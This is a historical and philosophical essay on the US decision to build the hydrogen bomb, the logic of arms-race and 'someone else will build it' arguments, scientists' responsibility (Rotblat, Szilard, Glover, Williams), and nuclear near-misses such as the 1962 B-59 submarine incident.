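The blast from a bomb with a hundred times the energy damages about 22 times the area, and a thousand times the energy damages 100 times the area. A hundred ordinary atomic bombs could therefore do about as much blast damage as one bomb a thousand times as powerful, provided a country could deliver them all.

This helps to explain how the majority answered the race argument. They thought it "by no means certain" that the Soviet Union would have a Super within a decade, which was too optimistic by about four years. Their main argument, which did not depend on that forecast, was that American work on the Super would not deter the Russians from building theirs, and that if the Russians used one, reprisals with the large American stock of atomic bombs would be "comparably effective". They therefore rejected premise 3 (our building it would reduce the harm), even though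 premise 1 (the rival will build it) might well be true.

The majority's reliance on atomic retaliation is hard to reconcile with their moral case against the Super. A reprisal with hundreds of atomic bombs would also slaughter civilians, so anyone who relies on that threat cannot object to the Super merely because it kills whole cities. The majority would have to reply that a weapon with no upper limit on its power is different in kind.

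The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, both Nobel laureates, signed a minority annex. They called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted Truman to say publicly that it would be wrong to start developing one, while inviting other countries to join "a solemn pledge" not to build such weapons. They thought that even without inspectors, the United States could very probably detect another country's preparations once they led to a test, and could retaliate with the atomic bombs it already had. According to the main report, which states the disagreement more clearly than the annexes do, the majority wanted the United States to give up the Super unconditionally, while the minority wanted its commitment to depend on the Soviet response.

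### The case for going ahead

The advocates included the physicists Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez, and Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy. McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, described their campaign in The New York Review of Books in 1982. Strauss wanted to commit, if necessary, about as much talent and money as had gone into the first atomic bombs. He told his fellow commissioners, "That is the way to stay ahead." McMahon sent the president a 5,000-word brief.

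Herbert York, a physicist and the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, summarised the reasoning of the hydrogen bomb's supporters in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975). They believed the Soviet Union would build the bomb, then known as the Super, sooner or later. If the United States gave it up, they argued, the country would become a second-class power at best, and at worst the decision would amount to surrender. They saw no moral difference between developing the Super and developing any other weapon.

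The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, put the argument most clearly. They did not ask for a crash programme, but they wrote that it "would be intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not, and that a unilateral American decision not to develop it would not stop others. These two claims match premises 2 and 1 almost word for word. The Chiefs gave premise 3, which the scientific advisers had denied, much less attention in these passages.

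The commissioners divided three to two against the Super, and Truman asked three officials to advise him: Dean Acheson, the secretary of state; Louis Johnson, the secretary of defense; and David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, who opposed a crash programme. Acheson's vote mattered most, since the other two disagreed. He talked to Oppenheimer and Conant and couldn't understand why they thought American restraint might lead the Soviet Union to hold back too. Bundy, who knew and admired Oppenheimer, adds that neither man ever gave solid reasons for this hope.

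By 19 January Truman had told Acheson that the Chiefs' position "made good sense". The three officials brought him their recommendation on 31 January, in a meeting that lasted seven minutes. According to Acheson's assistant for atomic energy, Truman asked, "Can the Russians do it?" Everyone nodded, and Truman said, "In that case, we have no choice."

Truman had asked whether the Soviet Union could build the hydrogen bomb, not whether it would do so regardless of what the United States did. Inferring intention from ability worked out better for him than for the CIA analysts who did the same in the missile-gap years and were badly wrong. If a Soviet monopoly would be as bad as the Joint Chiefs said, he also didn't need to be certain that the Soviets would build the bomb. But nobody in the seven-minute meeting seems to have examined whether a monopoly would be that bad, given how many atomic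 bombs the United States already had.

Secrecy made it less likely that anyone would. Acheson wanted advice on the Super from George Kennan, the State Department's head of policy planning, but Kennan did not know how many atomic bombs his country had. The president wanted to decide before the press took up the subject. He formally told the commission only to "continue its work" on the bomb, then secretly ordered an all-out effort in March.

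### Who tested what, and when

Nobody yet knew how to build the weapon. In March 1951, Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam worked out a two-stage design, in which a fission bomb compresses a separate charge of fusion fuel before igniting it. Every bomb design since then with no upper limit on its power has used this idea or something close to it. The table gives the main tests up to 1955, with explosive power in megatons (millions of tons of TNT).

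| Date | Country | Test | Power | Type of device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States | Mike | 10 | Two-stage, but weighed over 50 tons and used liquid fuel |
| November 1952 | United States | King | 0.5 | Fission only |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | RDS-6s, or "Layer Cake" | 0.4 | Partly fusion, one stage; an aircraft could carry it |
| 1 March 1954 | United States | Bravo | 15 | Two-stage, with solid fuel |
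| 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union | RDS-37 | about 1.5 | Two-stage; a bomber dropped it |

The American entries come from York. German Goncharov, a physicist who worked on the 1955 Soviet bomb, gives the Soviet dates and the 1953 yield. For the 1955 yield, Wellerstein (2014) explains in *Sakharov's turning point* that the Soviet designers had built a three-megaton bomb and set it off at half strength to limit fallout and other difficulties.

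Strauss thought the dates vindicated him. The Soviet Union had tested a thermonuclear device nine months after Mike, and he believed that if the United States had waited for that test, it might never have had time to catch up. Others said the United States had already waited too long. Time's *The Atom* describes the conclusions of two Washington reporters, who thought that opposition to the bomb had helped delay it and that the country had nearly lost its superiority in atomic weapons.

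The nine-month figure compares two very different devices. The Layer Cake burned a modest amount of fusion fuel inside a large fission bomb, and its designers could not scale it up indefinitely. King, an American bomb with no fusion fuel, was slightly more powerful. The first American and Soviet two-stage tests were three years apart. Still, Wellerstein and Geist (2017) point out in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* that the Layer Cake was about twenty times as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb and, unlike Mike, could be dropped from an aircraft. The American lead in two-stage bombs light enough for an aircraft was just under 21 months, from Bravo to the Soviet test of November 1955.

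### If the United States had waited

York used these dates to work out what would have happened if Truman had followed the committee's advice. He assumed that the Soviet Union would have ignored American restraint and that the United States would have kept improving its fission bombs and boosters. The Layer Cake test in August 1953 would have revealed Soviet work on fusion, and the United States would then have started a crash programme. It would already have had a fission bomb as powerful as the Layer Cake.

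In York's "worst plausible" case, the Soviet Union tests its two-stage bomb in November 1955, as it did. If the American programme takes as long as the real one, the first American test comes in April 1956. York thought it would probably have gone faster, because computers had improved a great deal, the booster tests would have provided data, and a Soviet lead would have brought the programme wider support. He put the American test between September 1955 and April 1956, from about two months before the Soviet test to about five months after. A few months would not have mattered much, because building a large number of weapons after a first test usually takes several years, and the United States had more factories to make them.

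York considered a second case more probable. Without the Mike and Bravo tests to show them that a much better kind of bomb existed, Soviet designers would not have tested one until 1957 or 1958, and the United States would still have been first.

The weak point is the assumption that American scientists would have found the two-stage design on schedule. Teller and Ulam found it during the last calculations for George, a 1951 fusion experiment that Los Alamos had added in response to the Soviet atomic bomb. Without Truman's order, George might not have happened, and scientists in a programme started in 1953 might not have had the idea as quickly. Even if they had not, the Soviet test of November 1955 would at least have shown the Americans that a better design existed. The real Soviet programme tested its own just under 21 months after news of Bravo, and a United States that was equally slow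 would have tested in about August 1957. That is considerably worse than York's worst case, though still well short of a permanent Soviet monopoly.

At its full yield of three megatons, the Soviet bomb had six times the energy of King. By the rule for blast damage, it would have damaged about 3.3 times the area, so three or four Kings could have damaged as much area as one Soviet bomb. Matching a bomb as big as Bravo would have taken closer to ten. In 1955 the United States had about 3,000 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union about 200. A Soviet leader who attacked during the months-long gap would have faced enormous retaliation if enough American bombers survived to deliver it, and a two-stage bomb did not make a surprise attack on the bombers' bases much easier than a large fission bomb did.

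Bundy found York's argument persuasive on technical grounds but not on political ones. If the United States had publicly stayed out and the Soviet Union had then appeared to make a breakthrough, he wrote, any president would have suffered "the heaviest kind of political damage". This explains well why Truman would not wait, but it justifies his decision less well, because damage to a president is not the harm that the Joint Chiefs had called intolerable. Political damage could have led to worse things, such as a panicky build-up much larger than the real one, but York had already assumed a large American reaction and still thought the country would have been safe.

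### What Stalin would have done

Andrei Sakharov, the physicist behind the Layer Cake and a co-inventor of the later two-stage bomb, answered the question that York had set aside. He later became the Soviet Union's best-known dissident, so he had no reason to flatter its former rulers or defend American hawks. In his memoirs he wrote that Stalin's government already understood what the new weapon could do and would have gone ahead regardless, taking American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness to exploit.

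Sakharov's motives were close to those of his American counterparts. According to von Hippel (2017), he justified his work by the danger that the other country would have a monopoly. If physicists on both sides reason this way, each programme gives the other its reason to continue, and both are right that their rival is building the bomb.

Sakharov worked inside the Soviet programme, but in 1950 he was 28 and was not among the men who made the decisions. The official record suggests that they paid close attention to American choices. *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* (Goncharov, 1996) starts with intelligence reports about the Super in 1945, which led to little more than some measurements and a small theoretical study. In March 1948 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in Britain who had worked on the American bomb and was spying for Moscow, handed over a detailed description of an American design.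 Three months later the Soviet government ordered its laboratories to find out whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible.

By mid-1949 Soviet officials had recommendations for a proper research programme. But Goncharov reports in *The Race Accelerates* (1996) that the leadership "held off on making any new decisions" until Truman announced his. Within four days of Truman's order, a special committee was discussing how to speed up the work, and on 26 February 1950 the government ordered a one-megaton Layer Cake, with a target completion date of 1954. This revises the account Bundy gave in 1982, when he could find no evidence of Soviet hesitation and thought Stalin might have decided before Truman did.

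The later American tests had similar effects. A month after Mike, Lavrenti Beria, who ran the Soviet bomb project, told its scientists to "marshal every effort" on the Layer Cake. After Bravo, the scientists realised that an effective design for much larger bombs must exist, and that it was neither of the kinds they had been pursuing. They found the two-stage principle that March and April. In 1975, without access to Soviet archives, York guessed that American tests provided this sort of stimulus. Goncharov's account largely supports his guess, although Soviet scientists had begun looking for a two-stage design before Mike.

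Soviet scientists may have learned more than that from Mike. Daniel Hirsch and William Mathews argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1990 that its fallout may have revealed the essential secret, that the fusion fuel burns under strong compression. The United States gave British scientists debris from the 1955 Soviet test, and they did learn this from it. Soviet scientists later said that they had bungled their own analysis of Mike's debris, so it remains doubtful that they learned the secret this way, but the effect of Bravo doesn't depend on whether they did.

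None of this shows that Stalin would have stopped. Leaders who wait to see what a rival does may only be delaying the expense. Soviet leaders had Fuchs's documents, knew that the Americans had studied the Super for years, and could not have checked that all work had ended. On this evidence, Sakharov was probably right that the Soviet Union would have pursued the bomb, but it might well have started later, spent less and taken several more years. York hoped that such a delay would last until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power, because he thought both were more interested in arms control than their predecessors. He gave them "much less than an even chance" of then preventing the weapon.

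### The test ban that nobody proposed to Stalin

Truman's advisers presented him with a choice between building the hydrogen bomb and giving it up alone. Bundy thought Truman chose correctly between the two, but complained that nobody had shown him a third option. The United States could have proposed to the Soviet Union that neither country carry out a thermonuclear test.

This proposal developed the pledge that Fermi and Rabi had suggested. Nobody could rely on an untested hydrogen bomb, and other countries could detect a large test from far away, as the United States had just done with the first Soviet atomic bomb. The proposal therefore would not have required inspectors on Soviet soil, which Moscow had refused to accept when it rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946. Theoretical work could have continued, so a Soviet violation would not have caught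 the United States unprepared.

The idea had problems that Bundy's essay does not fully work out. The two countries would have had to agree on what counted as a thermonuclear test. A ban strict enough to exclude the Layer Cake might also have excluded the American booster, which the scientific advisers wanted to keep. The Soviet Union may also have been worse at detecting tests. Beria's order after Mike refers only to "certain data transmitted to us" suggesting that the Americans had tested something of the kind. From that wording, it seems the Soviet government lacked reliable instruments of its own. Stalin might also have refused, and Bundy does not claim that he would have agreed.

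But the United States would have risked very little by asking. If the Soviet Union had refused in the spring of 1950, the American programme would have been delayed by a few months. If it had agreed and then broken the agreement in 1953, the United States would have been roughly where York's calculation begins. The offer would also have been much harder to attack in Congress than unilateral restraint. Oppenheimer understood the idea but told Kennan that any plan less strict than the 1946 one would cause too much argument inside the government to be ready in time. Nobody asked Fermi or Rabi to develop their proposal, and they did not lobby for it.

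Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American military science during the war, revived the idea in early 1952. He argued privately that the first true thermonuclear test would destroy the last chance to prevent these weapons, and he took a proposal to postpone it to Acheson. By then the two-stage design existed and the test was only months away. Acheson would not try to stop it. He thought the programme had become unstoppable, and Bundy thought he was almost surely right. Nobody put Bush's case to Truman, and the test, code-named Mike, took place days before the presidential election. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists recounts that one accusation against Oppenheimer at the 1954 hearings, which ended with him losing his security clearance, was that he had joined Bush in urging Acheson to delay the test.

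Bush's standstill would have been safer for the United States than the restraint proposed in 1949. By the time Bush proposed it, the Americans had a design that they could test within months if the Soviet Union refused to join or broke the agreement. The Soviet Union did not find an equivalent design until 1954. If the United States had held off testing, Soviet designers would not have learned from the Mike and Bravo tests that a better bomb was possible.

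### Two different questions

When Truman said he had no choice, he conflated two questions: whether American restraint would have stopped the Soviet Union, and whether restraint would have been safe even if it had not. Oppenheimer and Conant partly conflated them too. They had a strong argument that restraint would be safe, because the United States already had a stock of atomic bombs. But they also appealed to the power of example, which gave Acheson an easy reason to reject their advice.

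The notation from the first section separates them. Assume that Sakharov was right and the Soviet Union was certain to get the bomb, so that $p = p' = 1$. The condition for building then becomes

$$H - H' > D$$

Here $H$ is the expected harm if the Soviet Union alone has the hydrogen bomb, $H'$ the expected harm if both countries have it, and $D$ the danger that the American bomb adds. Even if a Soviet bomb was certain, the comparison still depends on how much worse a Soviet lead would have been than the stand-off that followed. York's dates suggest a lead of a few months, or perhaps 21 if American designers were unlucky, and the United States had about fifteen times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union. That makes $H - H'$ small, unless Soviet leaders could have used even a short lead to extract concessions. $D$ was above zero, because the force of the Bravo test was miscalculated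 and minutes of the General Advisory Committee from 1954 record "very serious problems" with the fallout from that year's tests.

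## Does "someone else will build it" excuse the builder?

If premise 1 is true and the rival will build the weapon whatever we do, as Sakharov believed of Stalin, a government can treat this as a reason to build its own. An individual scientist often treats it as an excuse, reasoning that it makes no difference whether he works on the weapon because it is coming anyway.

In his 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (published in Polish translation as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, 2003), the British philosopher Glover considered a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, truthfully, that someone else will do the work if he doesn't. Glover pointed out that a hired killer or someone running a gas chamber could make the same excuse, since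 somebody will always be willing to do those jobs, and hardly anyone would accept it. Yet consequentialists have trouble refuting it, because they think that only the consequences of an act make it right or wrong. If the consequences are the same either way, they seem to have no grounds for objecting.

### Four claims in one

"Someone else will build it" runs together four claims:

- The weapon will exist anyway.
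- It will exist as soon.
- It will be as dangerous.
- The same people will hold it.

The danger is the same with or without the builder only if someone else would build the weapon anyway, just as soon and just as powerful, and the same country would get it first. Usually people have good evidence only that the weapon will exist. When news of fission spread in January 1939, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week, according to Ord. An idea that obvious was bound to spread, but it did not follow that there would be a bomb by 1945, that later bombs would be a thousand times as powerful, or that the United States would have one before Germany did.

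If any of the claims is false, the builder's choice matters, and sometimes this counts in his favour. For example, if a more careless designer would replace him, the weapon is safer because he stays.

The arms-race argument assumes that it matters greatly who holds the weapon. A government that races because its rival would otherwise have the weapon alone therefore can't also say that its own programme makes no difference. It has to say that the programme makes things better, and defend that claim with the argument's other premises. A scientist inside the programme can consistently use the excuse that someone else would build the weapon, because his replacement would work for the same government. But if the bomb would have been ready on the same day without him, he also can't claim any credit for protecting his country from Hitler.

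### The cost of an earlier date

A sprint is an attempt to make the claim about timing false. Suppose it brings a weapon forward by ten years, the danger ends on the same date in either case, and the chance of a catastrophe is $r$ in every year that the weapon exists. The chance of a catastrophe during the ten extra years is then

$$1-(1-r)^{10}$$

The sprint adds about 9.6 percentage points of risk over those years if $r$ is 1 percent, and about 1 point if $r$ is 0.1 percent. Estimates of the real yearly risk from nuclear weapons vary widely. The builder is responsible for this extra risk even if the weapon was certain to be built eventually.

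The total chance of a catastrophe before the danger ends rises by somewhat less, because in some cases an early catastrophe replaces one that would have happened later. If the weapon would have existed for fifty years without the sprint, the increase is 5.8 percentage points at an annual risk of 1 percent, and still about 0.9 points at 0.1 percent.

The assumption about the end date matters more. Some events that might end the danger, such as a rival's collapse, may have little to do with when the weapon appeared. But if countries learn to control a weapon only by living with it for several decades, a sprint that starts the danger ten years earlier may also end it ten years earlier, without lengthening it. Someone defending a sprint on these grounds has to explain why the learning would also start sooner, and why the earlier years would be no more dangerous than the later ones.

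### Small contributions and side effects

Most people who work on a weapon barely change when it is finished. Glover used a story about bandits to argue that very small contributions can still count. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating, and each bandit takes one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. A week later they have moral doubts, so each bandit takes a single bean from every plate instead. Nobody notices the loss of one bean, so every bandit can say that he did no noticeable harm to anyone, but the villagers are as hungry as before.

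Glover concluded that when a harm is a matter of degree, each contributor is responsible for a fraction of it, however small. An election is different, because a vote affects the result only if it changes who wins.

The date of a bomb is more like the beans. If it depended smoothly on the amount of labour, three years' work by each of the 125,000 people employed at the Manhattan Project's peak would have brought it forward by about 13 minutes. If the bomb creates a 1 percent yearly risk of a catastrophe that kills 100 million people, 13 more minutes of that risk add about 24 expected deaths. At 0.1 percent, they add two or three. These numbers are illustrative, and the same method would credit each worker with ending the war with Japan 13 minutes sooner, if the bomb ended it. Even so, a contribution that is a tiny part of the project can have a larger effect than most things a person does.

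Derek Parfit, another British philosopher, made a similar point with his "harmless torturers", which the New Statesman retells. Each of a thousand torturers increases the pain of all thousand victims by an amount too small to feel, but together they cause agony. Parfit thought that an act that harms nobody may still be wrong because it and other people's acts together cause harm. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) examines this view.

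That view would cover the weapons scientist too, but his case is harder than the torturers'. A torturer who stays at home slightly reduces every victim's suffering, but a scientist who refuses the job doesn't make the weapon any less dangerous if an equally good replacement takes it. Answering him therefore takes Parfit's appeal to what people do together, not just dividing up the harm. Parfit later gave up that appeal. His rough draft *What We Together Do* (1988) defends act consequentialism, which judges each act by its own effects. In it he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to joint effects.

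A consequentialist can still count the other effects of refusing. Glover's scientist could do more useful research instead, while the other applicants probably did not choose their work for its benefit to society. His refusal on moral grounds might also influence his colleagues, whereas applicants who lost the job to him would only complain about the shortage of posts. People who despise their own work may also find it hard to behave well elsewhere.

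These effects often give good reasons to refuse, but Glover admitted that they don't always. An obscure scientist with a large family, little chance of other work, and colleagues who ignore him might do more good by accepting. People who are certain that he should refuse need a reason that does not depend on the results.

### George the chemist

Glover's obscure scientist closely resembles George, whom the philosopher Bernard Williams had invented a little earlier in *Against Utilitarianism*. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry, is in poor health and can't find a job. His wife has to work, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that does research into chemical warfare, which George opposes. If George refuses, the job will go to a man with no such scruples, who will do the research more energetically.

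A utilitarian, who aims to produce the greatest total welfare, will probably tell George to accept, because his family will be better off and the research will go more slowly. Williams objected that utilitarianism makes George as responsible for what the other man would do as for what he does himself. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021) discusses this idea under the name "negative responsibility". Williams also thought that George would lose his integrity if he treated his deepest convictions as one more item to trade off.

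Glover replied that George may keep his own conscience clear while other people are harmed. If the keener chemist develops a deadlier gas, its victims suffer because George refused. Williams had partly anticipated this, arguing that a man's revulsion may be his recognition that an act is wrong, rather than just an unpleasant feeling. But people sometimes have good reason to overrule a moral feeling, such as an atheist who still feels guilty about missing church. Glover also distinguished judging people from judging acts, so we can admire someone who can't bring himself to make poison gas and still think he should have taken the job.

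Glover's objection is strong if George's replacement would do more damage than George would. But if the replacement would do exactly the same work, George's refusal leaves no one outside his family worse off. So the closer "someone else will build it" is to being fully true, the less reason anyone has to complain about a scientist who refuses.

### Helping with a wrong

Another answer is that the scientist would be complicit. Someone who knowingly helps with a wrong shares responsibility for it, even if others would have managed without him. Politicians use a similar excuse for arms sales when they claim that they may sell weapons to an oppressive regime if its victims would be no worse off than without the sale. Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, calls this the "inconsequence argument". His main reply is that such sales often do make the victims worse off.

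That reply doesn't help when the politicians are right, but Justice Everywhere's *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes* offers one that might. An exporter who sells unconditionally intends to make the sale whether or not it leads to more deaths, and that intention may be wrong in itself. Scientists can apply the same point to themselves by asking whether they would stop if they learned that nobody would replace them. If they wouldn't, replaceability isn't their reason for doing the work.

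The complicity answer assumes, without showing, that the project is wrong. If building a bomb to deter Hitler was right, a physicist who helped was not complicit in any wrong. Scientists can use the answer to work out how they share the blame for a bad programme, but they first need the rest of the arms-race argument to judge whether the programme is bad.

### A belief that makes itself true

So far the rival's decision has been treated as fixed. But if the rival reasons the same way, each side's belief that the other will build can cause the other to build.

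With the invented figures used earlier, a government that treats its rival's choice as settled will build once it thinks the chance of a rival weapon is above about 7 percent. Suppose both governments initially put the chance at 10 percent. Both build, discover each other's programmes, and conclude that they were right to worry. Each faces an expected harm of 35, with 30 from the rival's weapon and 5 from its own. If both had put the chance at 5 percent, neither would have built the weapon or faced any harm from it.

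The two governments have the same aims and abilities in both versions, and only their initial beliefs differ. Discovering a rival programme after starting your own is therefore poor evidence that the rival would have built the technology if you hadn't.

Glover described a similar process he called a spiral, in which the number of people who do something influences how many do it next. When people sell a currency, for example, confidence in it falls and more people sell. Scientists can start spirals too, since every respected physicist who joins a weapons laboratory makes the work look more normal to the next one. Glover warned that it is hard to predict when a spiral will begin or how fast it will grow. He also thought that a country can't escape one by acting as though everyone else will follow its example. A state that disarmed without considering how its rivals would respond might be destroyed.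 Both governments in the example would need a way to convince each other that they were holding back.

### Rotblat and the people who stayed

By February 1939, Joseph Rotblat, then in Poland, had worked out that a bomb was possible and tried to put it out of his mind. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he explained that he began work after Germany invaded his country and used the deterrence argument to quiet his conscience. When he reached Los Alamos in early 1944, he saw how much effort the bomb required even from the United States and realised that Germany was very unlikely to have one in time. He stayed because he could not rule out that the Germans had found a shortcut.

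That March, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, remarked at dinner that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat, in *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 essay, called this a "disagreeable shock". But he stayed until he heard the news about the German project late that year, so the German threat had evidently kept him there.

Rotblat's departure was less simple than most retellings suggest. *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) reports his biographer Andrew Brown's view that the project pushed him out. Rotblat had kept his Polish citizenship, and a dispute over French scientists gave James Chadwick, the head of the British team, a reason to remove members who weren't British. Brown also notes that Rotblat went on teaching nuclear physics to people he knew would work on the British bomb. However, the dates slightly support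 Rotblat's account. Wellerstein places the French dispute in December 1944, while the essay *Joseph Rotblat* says that he asked to leave in November, as soon as Chadwick told him about the Germans. Rotblat may have sincerely wanted to leave, and Chadwick may also have been glad to let him go.

By Glover's reasoning, Rotblat's departure could have been most useful as an example to his colleagues. But Rotblat had to keep his reasons secret. He agreed to say he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland, and he did not publish his own account for forty years.

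Rotblat wrote that the reason he heard most often from scientists who stayed was scientific curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought most scientists had no moral scruples about it and were content to let others decide how to use their work. He did not list the belief that someone else would have done the job. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) reports that Richard Feynman, who was a young physicist at Los Alamos, later said that in the race against time he forgot to think about why he had joined.

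In March 1945, Groves and the undersecretary of war agreed that Germany's defeat would remove the "race element" but not the need to go ahead, according to a memorandum that Byers quotes. Groves also worried that holding back the bomb would ruin the reputations of everyone who had authorised the work.

### Szilard's petition

The scientists who signed Leo Szilard's petition to President Truman were protesting what the government would do with the bomb. They had already finished most of their work, so they were not threatening to withhold it. The Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, where they worked, had largely solved its main problems by the time they signed the final version on 17 July 1945, the day after the first bomb test.

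In *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, Szilard first asked Truman not to use atomic bombs in the current phase of the war. That version got 59 signatures. To attract more, he rewrote it to allow their use if the United States published its surrender terms and Japan refused them. The final text had 70 signatures, including his own, so the concession gained him few signatures. In *Szilard Petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, Szilard (1945) reminded colleagues at other sites that people blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, and argued that the scientists would have far less excuse for keeping quiet.

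The petition also warned that a nation that set the precedent of using the bomb might be responsible for "opening the door" to devastation on an unimaginable scale. This contradicts the excuse that someone else would have used it eventually, because the first country to do so changes what others think they may do. Officials later compiled lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and recorded when each one left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the text of Szilard's petition, infers that the lists were for retaliation. The lists also suggest that officials had views on which scientists they could replace.

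### Who could be replaced?

Frisch's defence that the idea was reasonably obvious was true of a chain reaction, but much less true of a bomb using fast neutrons, the idea that made his memorandum with Peierls important. Ord reports that the American programme missed this idea for two years, until the British explained it. Soviet scientists worked it out independently, so it would have emerged without the memorandum, but probably later and among different people.

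Ord thinks that several individuals may have changed the date of the first bomb by a year or more. They include administrators such as Groves, whose appointment he calls a major turning point, and Lyman Briggs, who delayed the American programme by running it badly. If the yearly risk is 1 percent, building the bomb a year earlier adds about a percentage point of risk, which is a lot for one person to be responsible for. Ord warns that his list is subjective and biased towards people who turned out to matter, so it doesn't show how much difference a typical scientist would make.

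Large groups of scientists were harder to replace than individuals. Half of the German nuclear physicists cited in the literature before 1933 emigrated, and Ord thinks the resulting shortage of exceptional scientists was the main thing that might have made Germany unable to build a bomb. Most of the emigrants left to escape persecution rather than to protest weapons research, but a country that loses that many experts cannot easily replace them.

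Being replaceable is therefore a better excuse for a junior chemist than for Oppenheimer or Groves. The excuse is also weakest for the people whose refusal others would be most likely to notice and copy.

### "Nuclear weapons cannot be disinvented"

People who defend keeping nuclear weapons often say that nobody can disinvent them. Ward Wilson, a critic of the weapons, agrees but thinks this is irrelevant. He says no technology is ever disinvented, yet people abandon technologies all the time, either because something better comes along or because they realise the old one was never much good. People gave up the penny-farthing, an early bicycle with one enormous wheel, without disinventing it. Wilson thinks countries could also give up nuclear weapons, which he considers clumsy, oversized and not very useful.

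One weakness of the bicycle comparison is that someone who keeps a penny-farthing gains no power over people who have given theirs up, whereas the last country with nuclear weapons might gain a lot. Wilson also points out that in 68 years nobody had found a situation in which they really wanted to use the weapons. This doesn't show that the weapons are useless, because a deterrent is supposed to work without anyone firing it.

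He is still right that the slogan proves little. At most, it shows that the knowledge of how to build the weapons will survive, not how many there will be, how quickly anyone could fire them or who will own them. It doesn't apply to weapons that nobody has built yet. Knowledge was also a small part of what the first bombs required. According to Ord, separating uranium isotopes took about 60 percent of the Manhattan Project's budget, and for the main method, 89 percent of the cost went on building the plant. A country that dismantled its bombs and plants would keep the knowledge, but rearming would take time and a lot of equipment, giving other countries a chance to notice and respond. That chance is smaller than in 1945, because centrifuges developed after the war separate uranium about fifty times more efficiently.

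## Nuclear near-misses: what happened

A country that builds nuclear weapons has to store them, move them and decide when to fire them. Each of these has gone wrong many times since 1945. A near-miss is an event that could have led to nuclear use, or to an accidental nuclear explosion, but did not. These events are the main evidence on premise 4, that the danger we add by building is smaller than the harm we avert.

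In a crisis, people who already expect a war come close to using a weapon. In a false alarm, a warning system reports an attack that is not happening. In a weapons accident, a bomb falls, burns or starts to arm itself with no enemy involved. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a report for the London institute Chatham House, lists 13 cases between 1962 and 2002. Eight were crises, counting a misread NATO exercise, and five were false alarms. The report deliberately leaves out weapons accidents. It also warns that many other cases may remain unknown, and that the lack of known Chinese or North Korean cases does not mean there were none.

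If a near-miss could have happened between two countries that each had a few weapons and kept them off alert, the danger came from having nuclear weapons at all. Otherwise, the arms race added it.

### Cuba, October 1962

In October 1962 the United States found Soviet missile bases in Cuba, 90 miles from Florida, and blockaded the island. The arms race was a major reason the missiles were there. The Soviet Union was short of ICBMs but had many shorter-range missiles, which could reach the United States from Cuba.

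Four Soviet diesel submarines had sailed for the area on 1 October with nuclear torpedoes. Lewis and colleagues say each submarine carried three, but the National Security Archive (2022) says one. A plan in a Soviet report from that September was for one per submarine, which supports the lower number. According to Lewis and colleagues, the commanders could fire without Moscow's permission if depth charges ruptured the hull or the submarine came under fire on the surface. On the submarine B-59, three officers had to agree.

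On 27 October American destroyers found B-59 and dropped practice depth charges, small explosives meant as a signal to surface. Washington had told Moscow about the signal, but Moscow had not told the submarines. In the best-known account, from Vadim Orlov, who ran the radio intercept team on board, Captain Valentin Savitsky thought war might have begun and shouted, "We're going to blast them now!", but Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, calmed him down. The submarine surfaced. After the story came out at a 2002 conference in Havana, the director of the National Security Archive told reporters that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", as quoted in Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*.

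Arkhipov gave a different account in his only known public statement, a 1997 talk in Moscow. He said the submarine had already surfaced because its batteries were flat. When Savitsky climbed to the conning tower, American aircraft were passing 20 to 30 metres overhead with their searchlights on and firing more than 300 shells past the boat. Savitsky was blinded and could not tell what was happening. Arkhipov said a commander in that position might have ordered an emergency dive, and that once they were under water nobody would have asked whether the aircraft had been shooting at them or merely near them. He did not mention his own part, and he used the word "nuclear" only when quoting a newspaper headline.

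Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines, gave a third version in 2012. He said Savitsky did order a dive and call for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. In his account, Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

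Of these three, only Arkhipov was on the tower, and he had a reason to say little, because he thought the press reports were part of a plot to defame the Soviet armed forces. Orlov was below, and Ketov was on another submarine. The American ships' logs confirm the chase, the practice charges and the surfacing on the evening of 27 October, but they could not record what Savitsky said. He probably did call for the nuclear torpedo, since several crew members and Ketov agree on it. The popular story of a formal vote that Arkhipov alone blocked has much less support. Whichever version is right, the rules are disturbing, because they allowed a commander to use the weapon if his submarine was under fire on the surface.

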